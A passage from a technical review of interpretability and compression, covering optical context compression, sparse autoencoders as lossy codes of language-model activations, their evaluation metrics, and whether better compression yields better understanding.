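| 1,100–1,200 | 8 | 17.7 | 76.4% | 11.3 | 89.8% |
| 1,200–1,300 | 4 | 19.7 | 59.1% | 12.6 | 87.1% |

Precision stays near 97% up to a ratio of about ten and then declines, but the final row is based on four pages. Pages with more text may also have more complicated layouts, and their letters blur when the image shrinks. Wei and colleagues add that differences in output format make the measured precision slightly too low. On the same test at nearly 20 to 1, C3 scored 98.4% and DeepSeek-OCR scored 59.1%, so converting text to an image seems to reduce accuracy. However, a code made from text alone loses the page's layout, as *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) points out.

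These ratios are also based on the number of vectors, not the number of bits. For example, 1,250 text tokens at 17 bits each take about 21,000 bits, while 64 vision tokens would take about a million bits if each had 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each.

Here too, the decoder is a language model and can guess text from context. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) corrupted words and sentences so that the decoder could not predict them. DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%, while traditional systems that read text in separate stages lost much less. Much of the accuracy on normal pages therefore came from the decoder's knowledge of language. That may be acceptable for ordinary prose, but passwords, part numbers and unusual names are as unpredictable as the corrupted text. They also found that the system collapsed at around 10,000 text tokens, although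 it was meant to help with long contexts.

### Exact recall and correct answers

Most people who compress a prompt want a model to answer questions about it, and recovering the exact text is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Kuratov and colleagues cite KV-Distill, a method that shrinks a model's stored attention data by up to 100 times with negligible loss in question answering. For programming tasks, *Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* (2026) found that storing code as images retained more of a large program than compressing it as text, but blurred individual symbols, which text compression kept exact. The better choice depends on whether a task needs an overview of the program or details such as an exact variable name.

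Shortening the input can also lengthen the output. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026) compares the saving on input with the change in the length of the model's reasoning. Suppose images cut a 10,000-token input by a factor of ten, saving 9,000 tokens. If the model then writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, and each output token costs five times as much as an input token, the extra reasoning costs as much as 10,000 input tokens, which is more than the saving. Earlier measurements differ on whether reasoning gets longer. Bölük (2026) found that three of four commercial models wrote two to seven times more reasoning when the text came as images, while Sun and colleagues (2026) found that two open models wrote 5 to 19 times less.

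Tarasov and colleagues found the opposite failure, exact recall without correct answers, when they tested their optimised vectors on multiple-choice questions. They placed the vector before the original text, so the model could also read the text itself. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short passage, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing would give 25%. These figures cover only vectors from which the model could reproduce the text perfectly. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge in which the model had to write out its answer, it gave no valid answers, though a random vector in the same place did almost no harm.

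To find out why the vector lowered HellaSwag accuracy, Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to it in chosen layers. Blocking it in the first several layers restored normal accuracy, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. The early processing that unpacks the stored text therefore also disrupts the model's other work. The researchers say the main open problem is to make a single vector that is usable and still lets the model recover the text exactly.

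## Sparse autoencoders as a lossy code for activations

People can't read a model's activations by looking at the numbers, just as they can't read a paragraph from the vector that stores it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a short list of vectors from its dictionary, each multiplied by a strength. Researchers call these vectors features and hope that each one matches something the model represents. Even if some don't, the list is still a lossy code with a size and an error.

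### From activation to code and back

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the standard design, which works as follows:

1. Subtract a learned offset from the activation x.
2. Compute a score for every feature, as a weighted sum of the resulting numbers plus a learned constant.
3. Set negative scores to zero. The scores that remain are the strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, and they form the code.
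4. To decode, multiply each dictionary vector by its strength, add up the results and add the offset back. This gives the reconstruction x̂.

Training adjusts the weights, the dictionary and the offset together to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the error larger. Designers usually fix the length of every dictionary vector at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, for example by halving the strengths and doubling the lengths of the vectors.

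The penalty also lowers the strengths of the features that remain active. If an activation contains one feature at strength 5 and λ is 1, the sum of the squared error and the penalty, (5 − z)² + z, is smallest at z = 4.5, so the decoder reconstructs the feature at strength 4.5 instead of 5.

Gao and colleagues avoid this with TopK, a variant that keeps the k largest scores, sets the rest to zero and trains on squared error alone. Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the activation (3, 4.2), an encoder that uses the dictionary vectors as its weights computes scores of 3, 4.2 and 5.16. With k = 1, it keeps only 5.16, and the decoder outputs 5.16 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.10, 4.13).

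Part of a large dictionary can go unused because many features stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues lost up to 90% of features this way without countermeasures, but only 7% with them in their largest SAE, which has 16 million features and encodes activations from GPT-4.

### The size in bits

An SAE's code has more entries than the activation it encodes, often many times more, but nearly all of them are zero. Suppose 50 of 65,536 features are active. Listing them by number would take 50 × 16 = 800 bits, but their order doesn't matter, which saves 214 bits and leaves about 586. Storing each feature's strength in 8 bits adds 400, for a total of 986 bits. A raw activation with 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, about 66 times as many.

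However, the SAE's version only approximates the raw activation, so some of the saving comes from accepting an error. The receiver also needs the dictionary, whose 65,536 vectors of 4,096 numbers take up about 537 megabytes at 16 bits per number. The shorter codes would save that much space after roughly 67,000 activations.

Papers on SAEs usually report the number of active features instead of bits. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) describes an SAE as a sender and a receiver that share a dictionary, and defines the rate as the average number of active features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the sum of their strengths. Neither measure depends directly on the size of the dictionary. If the dictionary in the example grew from 65,536 features to 16.8 million, identifying the 50 active ones would take 400 more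 bits, but the count would still be 50.

Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which an infinitely large dictionary reconstructs every activation perfectly with a single active feature. This is the sparsest code possible if sparsity is measured by the number of active features. But the information is now all in the feature's index, just as a shelf number was enough to identify a novel when the decoder already had the library.

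### Choosing a dictionary by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose judging SAEs by description length, the number of bits needed to send the code. If L₀ features are active on average, D is the size of the dictionary and each strength takes B bits, the description length is at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

They apply this to GPT-2, whose activations have 768 numbers, with 7 bits for each strength or raw number.

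| Code | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The 768 numbers themselves | – | – | 5,376 |
| One feature for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | about 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, but they appear to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The SAE still has the shortest code, though it explains only 93% of the variance and they treat the other two codes as lossless.

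A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not produce a particularly small lossy code. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) reports a compressor for GPT-2's activations, trained to keep the code short and the model's predictions accurate. At one split point, it needed only 150 bits per token to match the uncompressed model's prediction error. Deeper layers needed more bits, so the comparison with the SAE is rough, but an SAE clearly uses many bits to keep its code in the form of a list.

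To choose a dictionary size, Ayonrinde and colleagues set a tolerated error, train SAEs with different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels that reach it, and pick the one with the shortest description. They tested this on images of handwritten digits. Small dictionaries needed many active features, so most of the bits went to recording feature strengths, and the features were small fragments of digits. Very large dictionaries needed few active features, but specifying which ones were active took many bits, and the features resembled whole digits from the training set. The shortest description came from a dictionary of intermediate size, whose features looked like pen strokes. They did not test this selection method on a language model.

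Description length can also show when a feature for a combination is worth adding. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present in 10% of activations. An SAE can keep these two features or use three, for "A alone", "B alone" and "both". Using three always lowers the average number of active features, because an activation with both A and B then needs one feature instead of two. The table gives the sum of the individual features' entropies for each arrangement.

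| How often A and B occur together | Active, two features | Active, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (by chance) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

A search for the sparsest code would add a feature combining A and B whether or not they often occur together, while a search for the shortest code would add it only when they do.

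### Variance explained by one direction

The standard measure of an SAE's error is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which a single direction can dominate. Many language models produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. These values are mostly the same whatever the text is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that they put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along one direction in the middle layers of ten models.

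The SAEs they trained reconstructed that direction almost perfectly. If the direction holds 99.9% of the variance, an SAE that misses a third of the remaining variance still has an FVE of 0.9997. Their SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B had an FVE of 0.9996 and left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. The two-coordinate example, where a code with an FVE of 0.98 lost everything the model used, is therefore plausible.

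The effect varies among published SAEs. Delisle and Tan divided the share of variance left unexplained outside the main direction by the share left unexplained overall. The median ratio was 2.1 for Google's Gemma Scope 2 and between 1.02 and 1.05 for its predecessor Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. It was 98.8 for Qwen Scope, but this comparison is partly unfair because the developers had excluded extreme activations from training. Leaving out about 0.8% of activations brought the ratio close to 1.

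To fix this, they remove the main direction before training the SAE and add its exact value back to the reconstruction. This requires one extra number per activation. It reduced the error outside the main direction by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% for the other models.

They also found that SAEs trained from different random starting points encoded the main direction with different features. In GPT-2, of the 50 features whose deletion most worsened the model's predictions, about 47 had no close match in a second SAE trained on the same data. Adding a penalty on feature strengths to the TopK objective raised the share of top features with a match from 6% to 95%, while the error and the number of active features changed by less than 1%. Two codes can therefore have the same sparsity and error but use different features.

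### Loss recovered and lost compute

The substitution test, which puts the reconstruction back into the model, avoids the problem of variance but raises a question of scale. How bad is an increase in cross-entropy of, say, 0.3 bits per token? Many papers answer with "loss recovered", which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define in a form equivalent to

(loss after deletion − loss with the reconstruction) ÷ (loss after deletion − original loss)

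Here "loss" is cross-entropy, and "deletion" means setting the activation to zero. The score is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for one that gives the same loss as deletion.

Deletion is a very easy baseline to beat, because zeroing the residual stream removes almost all the information available to the later layers. Suppose the original loss is 3 bits per token, the reconstruction raises it to 3.3, and deletion raises it to 18. The loss recovered is 14.7/15, or 98%. Against a milder baseline with a loss of 4.5 bits, the same reconstruction would score 80%.

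Gao and colleagues replace a language model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, then estimate how much training compute a model would need to reach the resulting loss. With their largest SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, even though the SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss on a scale where deleting the activations scores 0% and leaving them unchanged scores 100%.

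The two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as training compute grows. If ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.3 bits, a model whose loss rises by 0.3 bits performs like one trained with a tenth of the compute, even though the increase is small compared with the 15 bits lost by deletion. The same increase matters more in better models, since each further reduction in loss tends to take more compute than the last.

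Compute-equivalent loss requires a reliable curve of loss against compute, which few researchers have for the model they study. The 10% figure is also for only one SAE at one layer. Researchers tracing a computation through several layers may have to insert several SAEs, and their errors can add up.

Researchers still use loss recovered to evaluate SAEs. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports 97% to 99% for SAEs trained on ordinary activations. In the same experiments, deleting one component of the activation without using an SAE scored 92% to 95%, so a score in the nineties is weak evidence of an SAE's quality.

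### What newer benchmarks add

SAEBench scores more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, including whether a few features can detect a known concept and whether deleting features removes one concept without affecting others. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error did not reliably score better on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse on the usual fidelity measures but much better at separating concepts.

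Some of those other measures are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the evaluations by repeating them with different random seeds and tracking them during training. Two of the six test whether deleting chosen features affects only the intended concept, and on these, SAEs could score worse the longer they trained. In a comparison of four similar SAE designs, only seven of 34 scores could distinguish differences between the designs from random variation. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and none of the other three separated SAEs as clearly as squared error.

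Squared error is the most precise score available, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can score well on it without recovering the features that produced the activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Three of the designs reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.67, but one of these recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The TopK design recovered 99.9% of the features in this setting, but only 43% in a harder one.

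*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) makes a similar comparison on a real model, Gemma-3 1B, with six matched SAEs. The researchers tested how well the effects of individual features account for the model's behaviour when several features act together. Unexplained variance had rank correlations of only −0.11 to 0.03 with their two measures of failure, while a score based on the features' effects had correlations of 0.20 to 0.43.

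### What the error contains

The error vector is the activation minus its reconstruction. If an SAE lacks some features, the error should contain their vectors, and a linear formula applied to the activation could pick them out. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted such formulas on 150,000 activations and tested them on 97,000 others, using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

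Formulas that take the original activation as input explained about half of the variance in the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. They predicted the vector's squared length better, usually explaining 70% to 95% of the variance. The tokens that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly were mostly the same as for smaller ones. But someone who has only the code can't use these formulas to repair the reconstruction, because they don't have the original activation.

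Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that the formula misses nonlinear error. In middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, growing the dictionary by several orders of magnitude reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. In other layers, the nonlinear error shrank somewhat as dictionaries grew. Allowing more active features also reduced it.

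Several tests suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features than the linear part. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part, the SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to describe in words. A slower, more exact search for the best feature strengths reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part, so a weak encoder isn't the main cause of the nonlinear part.

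*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on clinical text for Gemma 2 9B had less error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and that a larger share of it was nonlinear. This suggests that some of the linear error consists of features that an SAE can learn but that a general dictionary has no room for.

Gao and colleagues had already seen signs of an error that no dictionary size removes. In the curve they fitted to SAEs for GPT-4, this error is about 20% of the variance with 32 active features and 18% with 128. These figures are extrapolations to an infinitely large dictionary. Gao and colleagues suggested that the activations might contain unstructured noise.

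Noise would produce something close to a floor in the error because enlarging the dictionary adds few bits to the code. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to the index of each active feature, so a code with 32 active features gains 32 bits. If the noise consists of 4,096 independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, those 32 bits would reduce the squared error by only about 1%, even with an ideal code. Noise is only one possible source of the constant term, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the term's origin as unresolved. The review also warns that researchers use "dark matter" for several different quantities.

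Both the linear and the nonlinear parts of the reconstruction error affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues added one part at a time back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. Each addition reversed some of the increase in cross-entropy, roughly in proportion to the part's size.

Researchers have disagreed about whether SAE errors are unusually damaging. Gurnee (2024) found that SAE errors raised cross-entropy more than random changes of the same length. Later work found no such difference when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another. The original comparison may therefore have made SAE errors look worse than they are, because changes in arbitrary directions affect a model's output less than changes along directions in which real activations vary.

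### Equal error, different readable signals

Two sparse autoencoders can have equally large reconstruction errors and the same number of active features, yet lose different parts of an activation. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) studies how this loss affects linear readouts. A linear readout is a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, fitted to predict a quantity such as whether the text is in French. Deshpande fits one readout to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, penalising large weights in both, and compares their predictions.

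Two SAEs can make errors that are equal in size but different. Suppose two texts have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one SAE's reconstructions are too large by half in the first coordinate while another's are too large by half in the second.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Squared error | Active features per text | Readout for text 1 | Readout for text 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
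| First SAE | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Second SAE | (1, 0) | (0, 1.5) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Each readout has a target output of 1 for its own text and 0 for the other. With the weight penalty used here, the original activations give 0.50. The first SAE preserves only the readout for text 2, and the second only the readout for text 1. Deshpande proves that such pairs exist for every positive weight penalty.

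His decoder-preserving SAE adds a term to the training objective that penalises differences between the two sets of predictions, averaged over randomly chosen targets. The objective also keeps the squared-error term, because without it an SAE could rotate all the activations. The rotation would not change the predictions of any refitted readout, but it would make the reconstructions useless to the model's later layers, whose weights are fixed.

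Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with about 31 active per token. Within each pair, the decoder-preserving SAE had 10.6% to 11.4% less readout distortion than the ordinarily trained one, and its squared error was no higher. This gain was an average over many possible readouts. The decoder-preserving SAE was clearly better for 67% to 69% of random targets and clearly worse for 9% to 10%. In earlier runs with a stronger penalty, distortion fell by 24%, but squared error rose by about 7%.

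Weighting the penalty towards a chosen family of readouts can also reduce their distortion. On artificial data, this cut the distortion by 25% without a measurable increase in squared error. As with Dubois and colleagues' compressors, someone has to choose the family in advance.

Preserving refitted readouts did not always preserve behaviour. In the substitution test on ordinary web text, the new SAEs had 1% to 3% lower KL divergence than their counterparts. But in all three pairs, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs on a task that requires the model to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

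The method also did not make individual concepts easier to find in the code. Deshpande trained one more pair of SAEs on Pythia-160M and tried to detect labelled concepts from five features at a time. The decoder-preserving SAE did slightly worse than the other. A readout can use the whole reconstruction, so a concept may remain readable even when its signal is spread over many features.

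## Whether a better code is easier to understand

Deshpande trained SAEs to keep more readable information in the reconstruction, but this did not make concepts easier to find in the code. The result fits poorly with a long tradition of treating good compression and understanding as much the same thing.

### The argument that understanding is compression

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin's slogan is "comprehension is compression". The argument for it is that a regularity lets someone predict one part of the data from another, so they don't need to store the part they can predict. An explanation states regularities, so a better explanation should leave less to store. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives the example of Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. With the laws and a few numbers for each orbit,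 anyone can work out where a planet will be.

The minimum description length principle puts this into a formula. If L is a length in bits, D the data and M a model of the data, then M compresses D when

L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the model, and the second is the number needed to record whatever the model fails to predict. Suppose a weather station records each hour as rainy or dry, using 24 bits a day. If each day's rain always falls in one unbroken six-hour band, the station only needs to record the starting hour, which takes 5 bits because there are 19 possibilities. Stating the rule might take 500 bits, so the total would be shorter after 27 days. Someone who knows the rule can also predict that rain that began at noon will stop at six. A model that merely lists the data saves no bits, because the formula includes L(M).

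Some work on neural networks fits the argument. Chan and colleagues (2024) formally proved lower bounds on how well a network performs a task and, according to Ayonrinde and colleagues, found that understanding the network better led to shorter proofs. In the AXRP interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross says that the nonlinear operations seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress, which he takes as a sign that researchers most need to understand those parts better.

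Queloz and Beckmann, who call compression the "shadow" of understanding, accept that the two are linked but deny that they are identical. A stenographer could copy Brahe's records in shorthand and get a much thinner book without learning anything about the planets. On their account, understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. Such a model compresses because it makes predictions, but data can also be compressed without one.

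They also give a social explanation for why people prize short principles. Experts need to show quickly that they can be trusted, and teachers need to explain what they know in conversation. A network trained only to predict has neither need, so it may end up with what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated for people to follow.

### The zip-file objection

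The forum post *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* credits a user called jake_mendel with the objection that compressing a network is not the same as understanding it. The post suggests that zip probably compresses a network's weights better than any current interpretability technique does, yet having the zip file doesn't help anyone understand the network.

One commenter on the post suspects that zip works only because trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, and the standard computer format for numbers wastes bits on such values. The commenter proposes zipping random numbers drawn from a bell curve and comparing the savings. If they were about the same, the savings would not come from anything specific to the trained network.

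A better compressor wouldn't necessarily make the code easier to understand. A code that reached the entropy limit would look like a series of coin flips, because any pattern left in it could be used to shorten it further. A person could therefore learn from its bits only by using the decoder.

Another commenter objects that zip works on a list of numbers, while people want to understand the functions those numbers define. For example, the matrix with rows (0.588, −0.809) and (0.809, 0.588) only rotates a vector by 54 degrees (the comment says 36). Storing the matrix as four 32-bit numbers takes 128 bits. Nine bits are enough to specify any whole-degree rotation, but zip cannot find that shorter description from the four numbers.

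SAEs are used to find short descriptions of activations, while *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a method for finding short descriptions of the parameters that matter each time the model runs. The paper acknowledges that this is only a proxy for what researchers want, a short description of the computation itself. Even a complete description can fail to make a network easier to understand. A network's training data, design and training algorithm together determine what it does, apart from chance, but someone who had all three would still have to train the network to find out how it behaves.

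### Parts that can be read separately

The usual reply to the zip-file objection is that an explanation must have parts that make sense on their own. *A framing for interpretability* makes this point about software, where a Python file is easier to follow than the compiled program partly because it is modular.

The forum post offers locally decodable codes as a formal version of this idea. With such a code, a reader can recover any one bit of the original message by looking at only a few bits of the code, even if some of the code is damaged. The Hadamard code is a standard example. For every possible subset of the message's bits, it records whether the number of 1s in the subset is odd (1) or even (0). The message 101 has eight subsets:

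| Subset of positions | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To find the first bit of the message, the reader picks two subsets that differ only in whether they include position 1, such as "2, 3" and "1, 2, 3". Their code bits are 1 and 0, which differ, so the first bit must be 1. The eight code bits form four such pairs. If one bit is damaged, only one pair gives the wrong answer, so a reader who picks a pair at random is still right three times in four.

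The drawback is that a message of 100 bits would need a code of 2¹⁰⁰ bits. The post notes that any code that needs only two look-ups must grow exponentially with the length of the message. It suggests that understanding may involve a similar conflict between a short description and one that gives quick answers.

The analogy is loose, because locally decodable codes make messages longer so that they can survive damage. If nothing is damaged, quick access doesn't require such a code, since anyone can read any bit of the original message with a single look-up. A zip program can also compress a file in separate blocks, so that a reader only has to expand one block, though the compressed file is somewhat larger. But a network zipped in blocks is no easier to understand than one zipped whole. People who want to understand a network rarely need the value of a particular weight, and one commenter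 asks why the parts of an explanation should correspond to parts of the original file at all.

Ayonrinde and colleagues state a requirement that fits SAEs better, called independent additivity. The explanation of several features together should be the sum of their separate explanations, as "big", "blue" and "ball" add up to "big blue ball". Without this, a reader would have to learn how the features interact, and a dictionary of 65,536 features has more than two billion pairs.

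An SAE's decoder adds up vectors, so the reconstructions are additive by design, but the English descriptions of the features may not combine in the same way. For example, a fake gun is not something that is both fake and a gun. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* therefore treats independent additivity as an assumption that anyone who interprets a model through SAE features has to make.

The requirement still allows some links between features. Suppose half of all activations concern animals, and half of those concern birds. A conventional SAE might learn one feature for birds and another for other animals. Each is active a quarter of the time and takes 0.81 bits to encode, for a total of 1.62. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a tree in which one feature marks whether there is an animal, which takes 1 bit, and a second marks whether it is a bird. The second is encoded only when there is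 an animal, so it adds 0.5 bits on average. This code is shorter, at 1.5 bits, and closer to how people sort animals. But it raises the average number of active features from 0.5 to 0.75, so an SAE trained to keep that number low would not learn it.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) makes the reply part of a general theory. In this theory, an explanation must describe each part well enough for someone to reconstruct what that part does, which rules out empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function". Its length is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and how they connect, plus the number needed to relate the parts to concepts that people already have. Restructuring a network to shorten its description improves the explanation only if the first number falls by at least as much as the second rises. If a new set of parts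 takes 300 fewer bits to describe but 400 more to relate to human concepts, the explanation is worse. A zip file fails in this way because its parts correspond to nothing a person recognises.

How hard a description is to understand depends on the reader, and there is no standard way to measure it. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always improves the explanation if the coding scheme gives shorter codes to descriptions that people find easier. But this condition builds the desired result into the choice of scheme. Whether such a scheme would find short descriptions of real networks depends on what they call explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system. Their proofs don't assume this conjecture.

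A code with readable parts can still contain unreadable information. Cunningham, in *Distilled Representations Research Agenda*, trained small autoencoders to compress strings of binary digits into half as many numbers. A penalty pushed each number to match one digit from the first half of the string. The numbers came close to those digits, but their small deviations encoded the second half. For example, a reader might take both 0.98 and 1.02 for a 1, while the decoder uses the difference to recover another digit. Cunningham removed most of the hidden information by training eight autoencoders and then a new encoder whose codes had to work with any of the eight decoders. Each decoder interpreted the deviations differently, so only the readable part was common to all of them.

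### Measuring polysemanticity

Adding up explanations also requires each feature to have one meaning. A feature is monosemantic if it matches a single concept and polysemantic if it mixes several. Mencattini and colleagues treat polysemanticity as a third quantity alongside rate and distortion, much as Blau and Michaeli treated realism.

Measuring it requires a list of the true concepts, each with its own direction in the activation space. For each feature, one finds the concept whose direction is closest, squares the cosine of the angle between them and subtracts the result from 1. The SAE's polysemanticity is the average over its features:

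P = average of (1 − largest cos²)

A feature that points exactly along one concept scores 0. A feature halfway between two perpendicular concepts is at 45 degrees to both, so it scores 1 − ½ = 0.5. An equal mixture of three perpendicular concepts scores 0.67.

The rate-distortion-polysemanticity function is the smallest rate that any SAE in a given class can achieve with distortion no greater than D and polysemanticity no greater than P. Rate again means the average number of active features, and distortion means squared error. The first theorem is that tightening the limit on polysemanticity can never lower the smallest rate or the smallest distortion. This is because a tighter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, and the best of a smaller set can't beat the best of a larger set that contains it.

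Mencattini and colleagues say that monosemanticity is "never a free lunch", which is a little stronger than what they prove. Under their theorem, the penalty can be zero, as they acknowledge elsewhere. For example, merging two concepts saves nothing if they never occur together and the dictionary has room for both.

### What keeping concepts apart costs

To calculate the price, they assume that every concept is either absent or present at strength 1, and that the concepts' directions are perpendicular and have length 1. For each concept present in an activation, a monosemantic SAE can activate the matching feature, which adds 1 to the number of active features, or leave it out, which adds 1 to the squared error. An SAE that never reports an absent concept, and never uses two features for the same one, therefore satisfies

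rate + distortion = average number of concepts present

Suppose concepts A and B only ever appear together, in 20% of activations. The average number of concepts present is 0.4.

| Code | Rate | Distortion | Sum | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, for A alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Separate features for A and B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| One merged feature for A and B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

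The merged feature reconstructs everything with half as many active features. A monosemantic SAE needs twice the rate to reach the same error, and has an error of 0.2 if the rate is kept the same.

Much of this penalty comes from counting active features instead of bits. An arithmetic coder that models A and B as always occurring together would use 0.72 bits for A and none for B, so the separate features would take no more bits than the merged one. Merging saves bits only if each feature has to be encoded without reference to the others.

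Merging can also reduce error when the concepts sometimes appear separately, if the dictionary has room for only one feature to cover both. Suppose A and B occur together in 20% of activations, A alone in 5% and B alone in 10%. A feature for B misses A whenever A is present, for an error of 0.25, and a feature for A misses B whenever B is present, for an error of 0.30. A merged feature that is active only when both are present is wrong only when one appears alone, for an error of 0.15. In general, merging beats both alternatives when the concepts appear together more often than either appears alone.

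This condition depends on how often the concepts occur together, not on their correlation. Two independent concepts that are each present in 80% of activations have no correlation, but they occur together in 64% and each appears without the other in only 16%, so merging them lowers the error. If concept B is present in 10% of activations and concept A in 4%, always with B, their correlation is about 0.6, but a feature for B alone is still better than a merged one. Mencattini and colleagues argue that correlation, which earlier work had blamed for mixed features, is at best a rough guide.

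They conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising the rate or the distortion requires different training data, not a different design or training method. That is a strong claim for such a simple setting. Apart from the first theorem, the results assume that the features are plain sums of true concepts, and that someone knows the concepts and how often each combination occurs. The assumption of perpendicular directions is especially restrictive, because a space with 768 dimensions, such as GPT-2's, has room for only 768 of them. Researchers train dictionaries of 25,000 features on that space because they expect it to represent far more than 768 concepts.

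Mencattini and colleagues partly address this with simulations. They generated activations from 20 concepts in a six-dimensional space, so the concepts' directions could not all be perpendicular. They then trained TopK SAEs with one to eight active features and varied the strength of a penalty on polysemanticity. As predicted, SAEs with purer features had higher error at a given rate, or needed a higher rate for a given error. In a smaller demonstration, training rotated the features of an almost monosemantic SAE into mixtures because this lowered the error.

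*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in vision models. SAEs designed to account for where things are in an image produced more interpretable features but somewhat worse reconstructions.

### Testing the existing scores

Researchers rely on substitutes for P because nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real language model. Mencattini and colleagues reason that if a substitute tracks polysemanticity, it should show the same trade-off. They compared the SAEBench scores of pairs of Gemma SAEs in which one SAE was at least as good as the other on both rate and distortion and better on at least one. That SAE should be the more polysemantic. For five of the nine scores, the table gives the share of pairs in which the score ranked the other SAE as more polysemantic. This share would be 0 for a perfect measure and 0.5 for a random one.

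| Score | What it tests | TopK SAEs | ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | Whether a language model can describe the features | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Unlearning | Whether deleting features removes chosen knowledge | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Absorption | Whether specific features displace general ones | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Splitting | Whether several features divide up one concept | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few features can detect a known concept | 0.35 | 0.71 |

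(ReLU SAEs are the standard design.) No score clearly passes, and AutoInterp, the most expensive, does worst.

However, the theorem compares the best possible SAEs under two different sets of limits, and does not determine how any two particular SAEs compare. A badly trained SAE can be worse than a well-trained one on rate, distortion and polysemanticity all at once, and the test would count this against a score that correctly preferred the well-trained SAE. AutoInterp's result could therefore mean that it fails to measure polysemanticity, or that the more accurate SAEs in this collection also had clearer features. Mencattini and colleagues present the audit as evidence of a problem with current evaluations, not as a measurement of interpretability. Chanin's separate audit, which used repeated runs instead of this theorem, is stronger evidence that some of the scores are unreliable.

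### Two concepts or one

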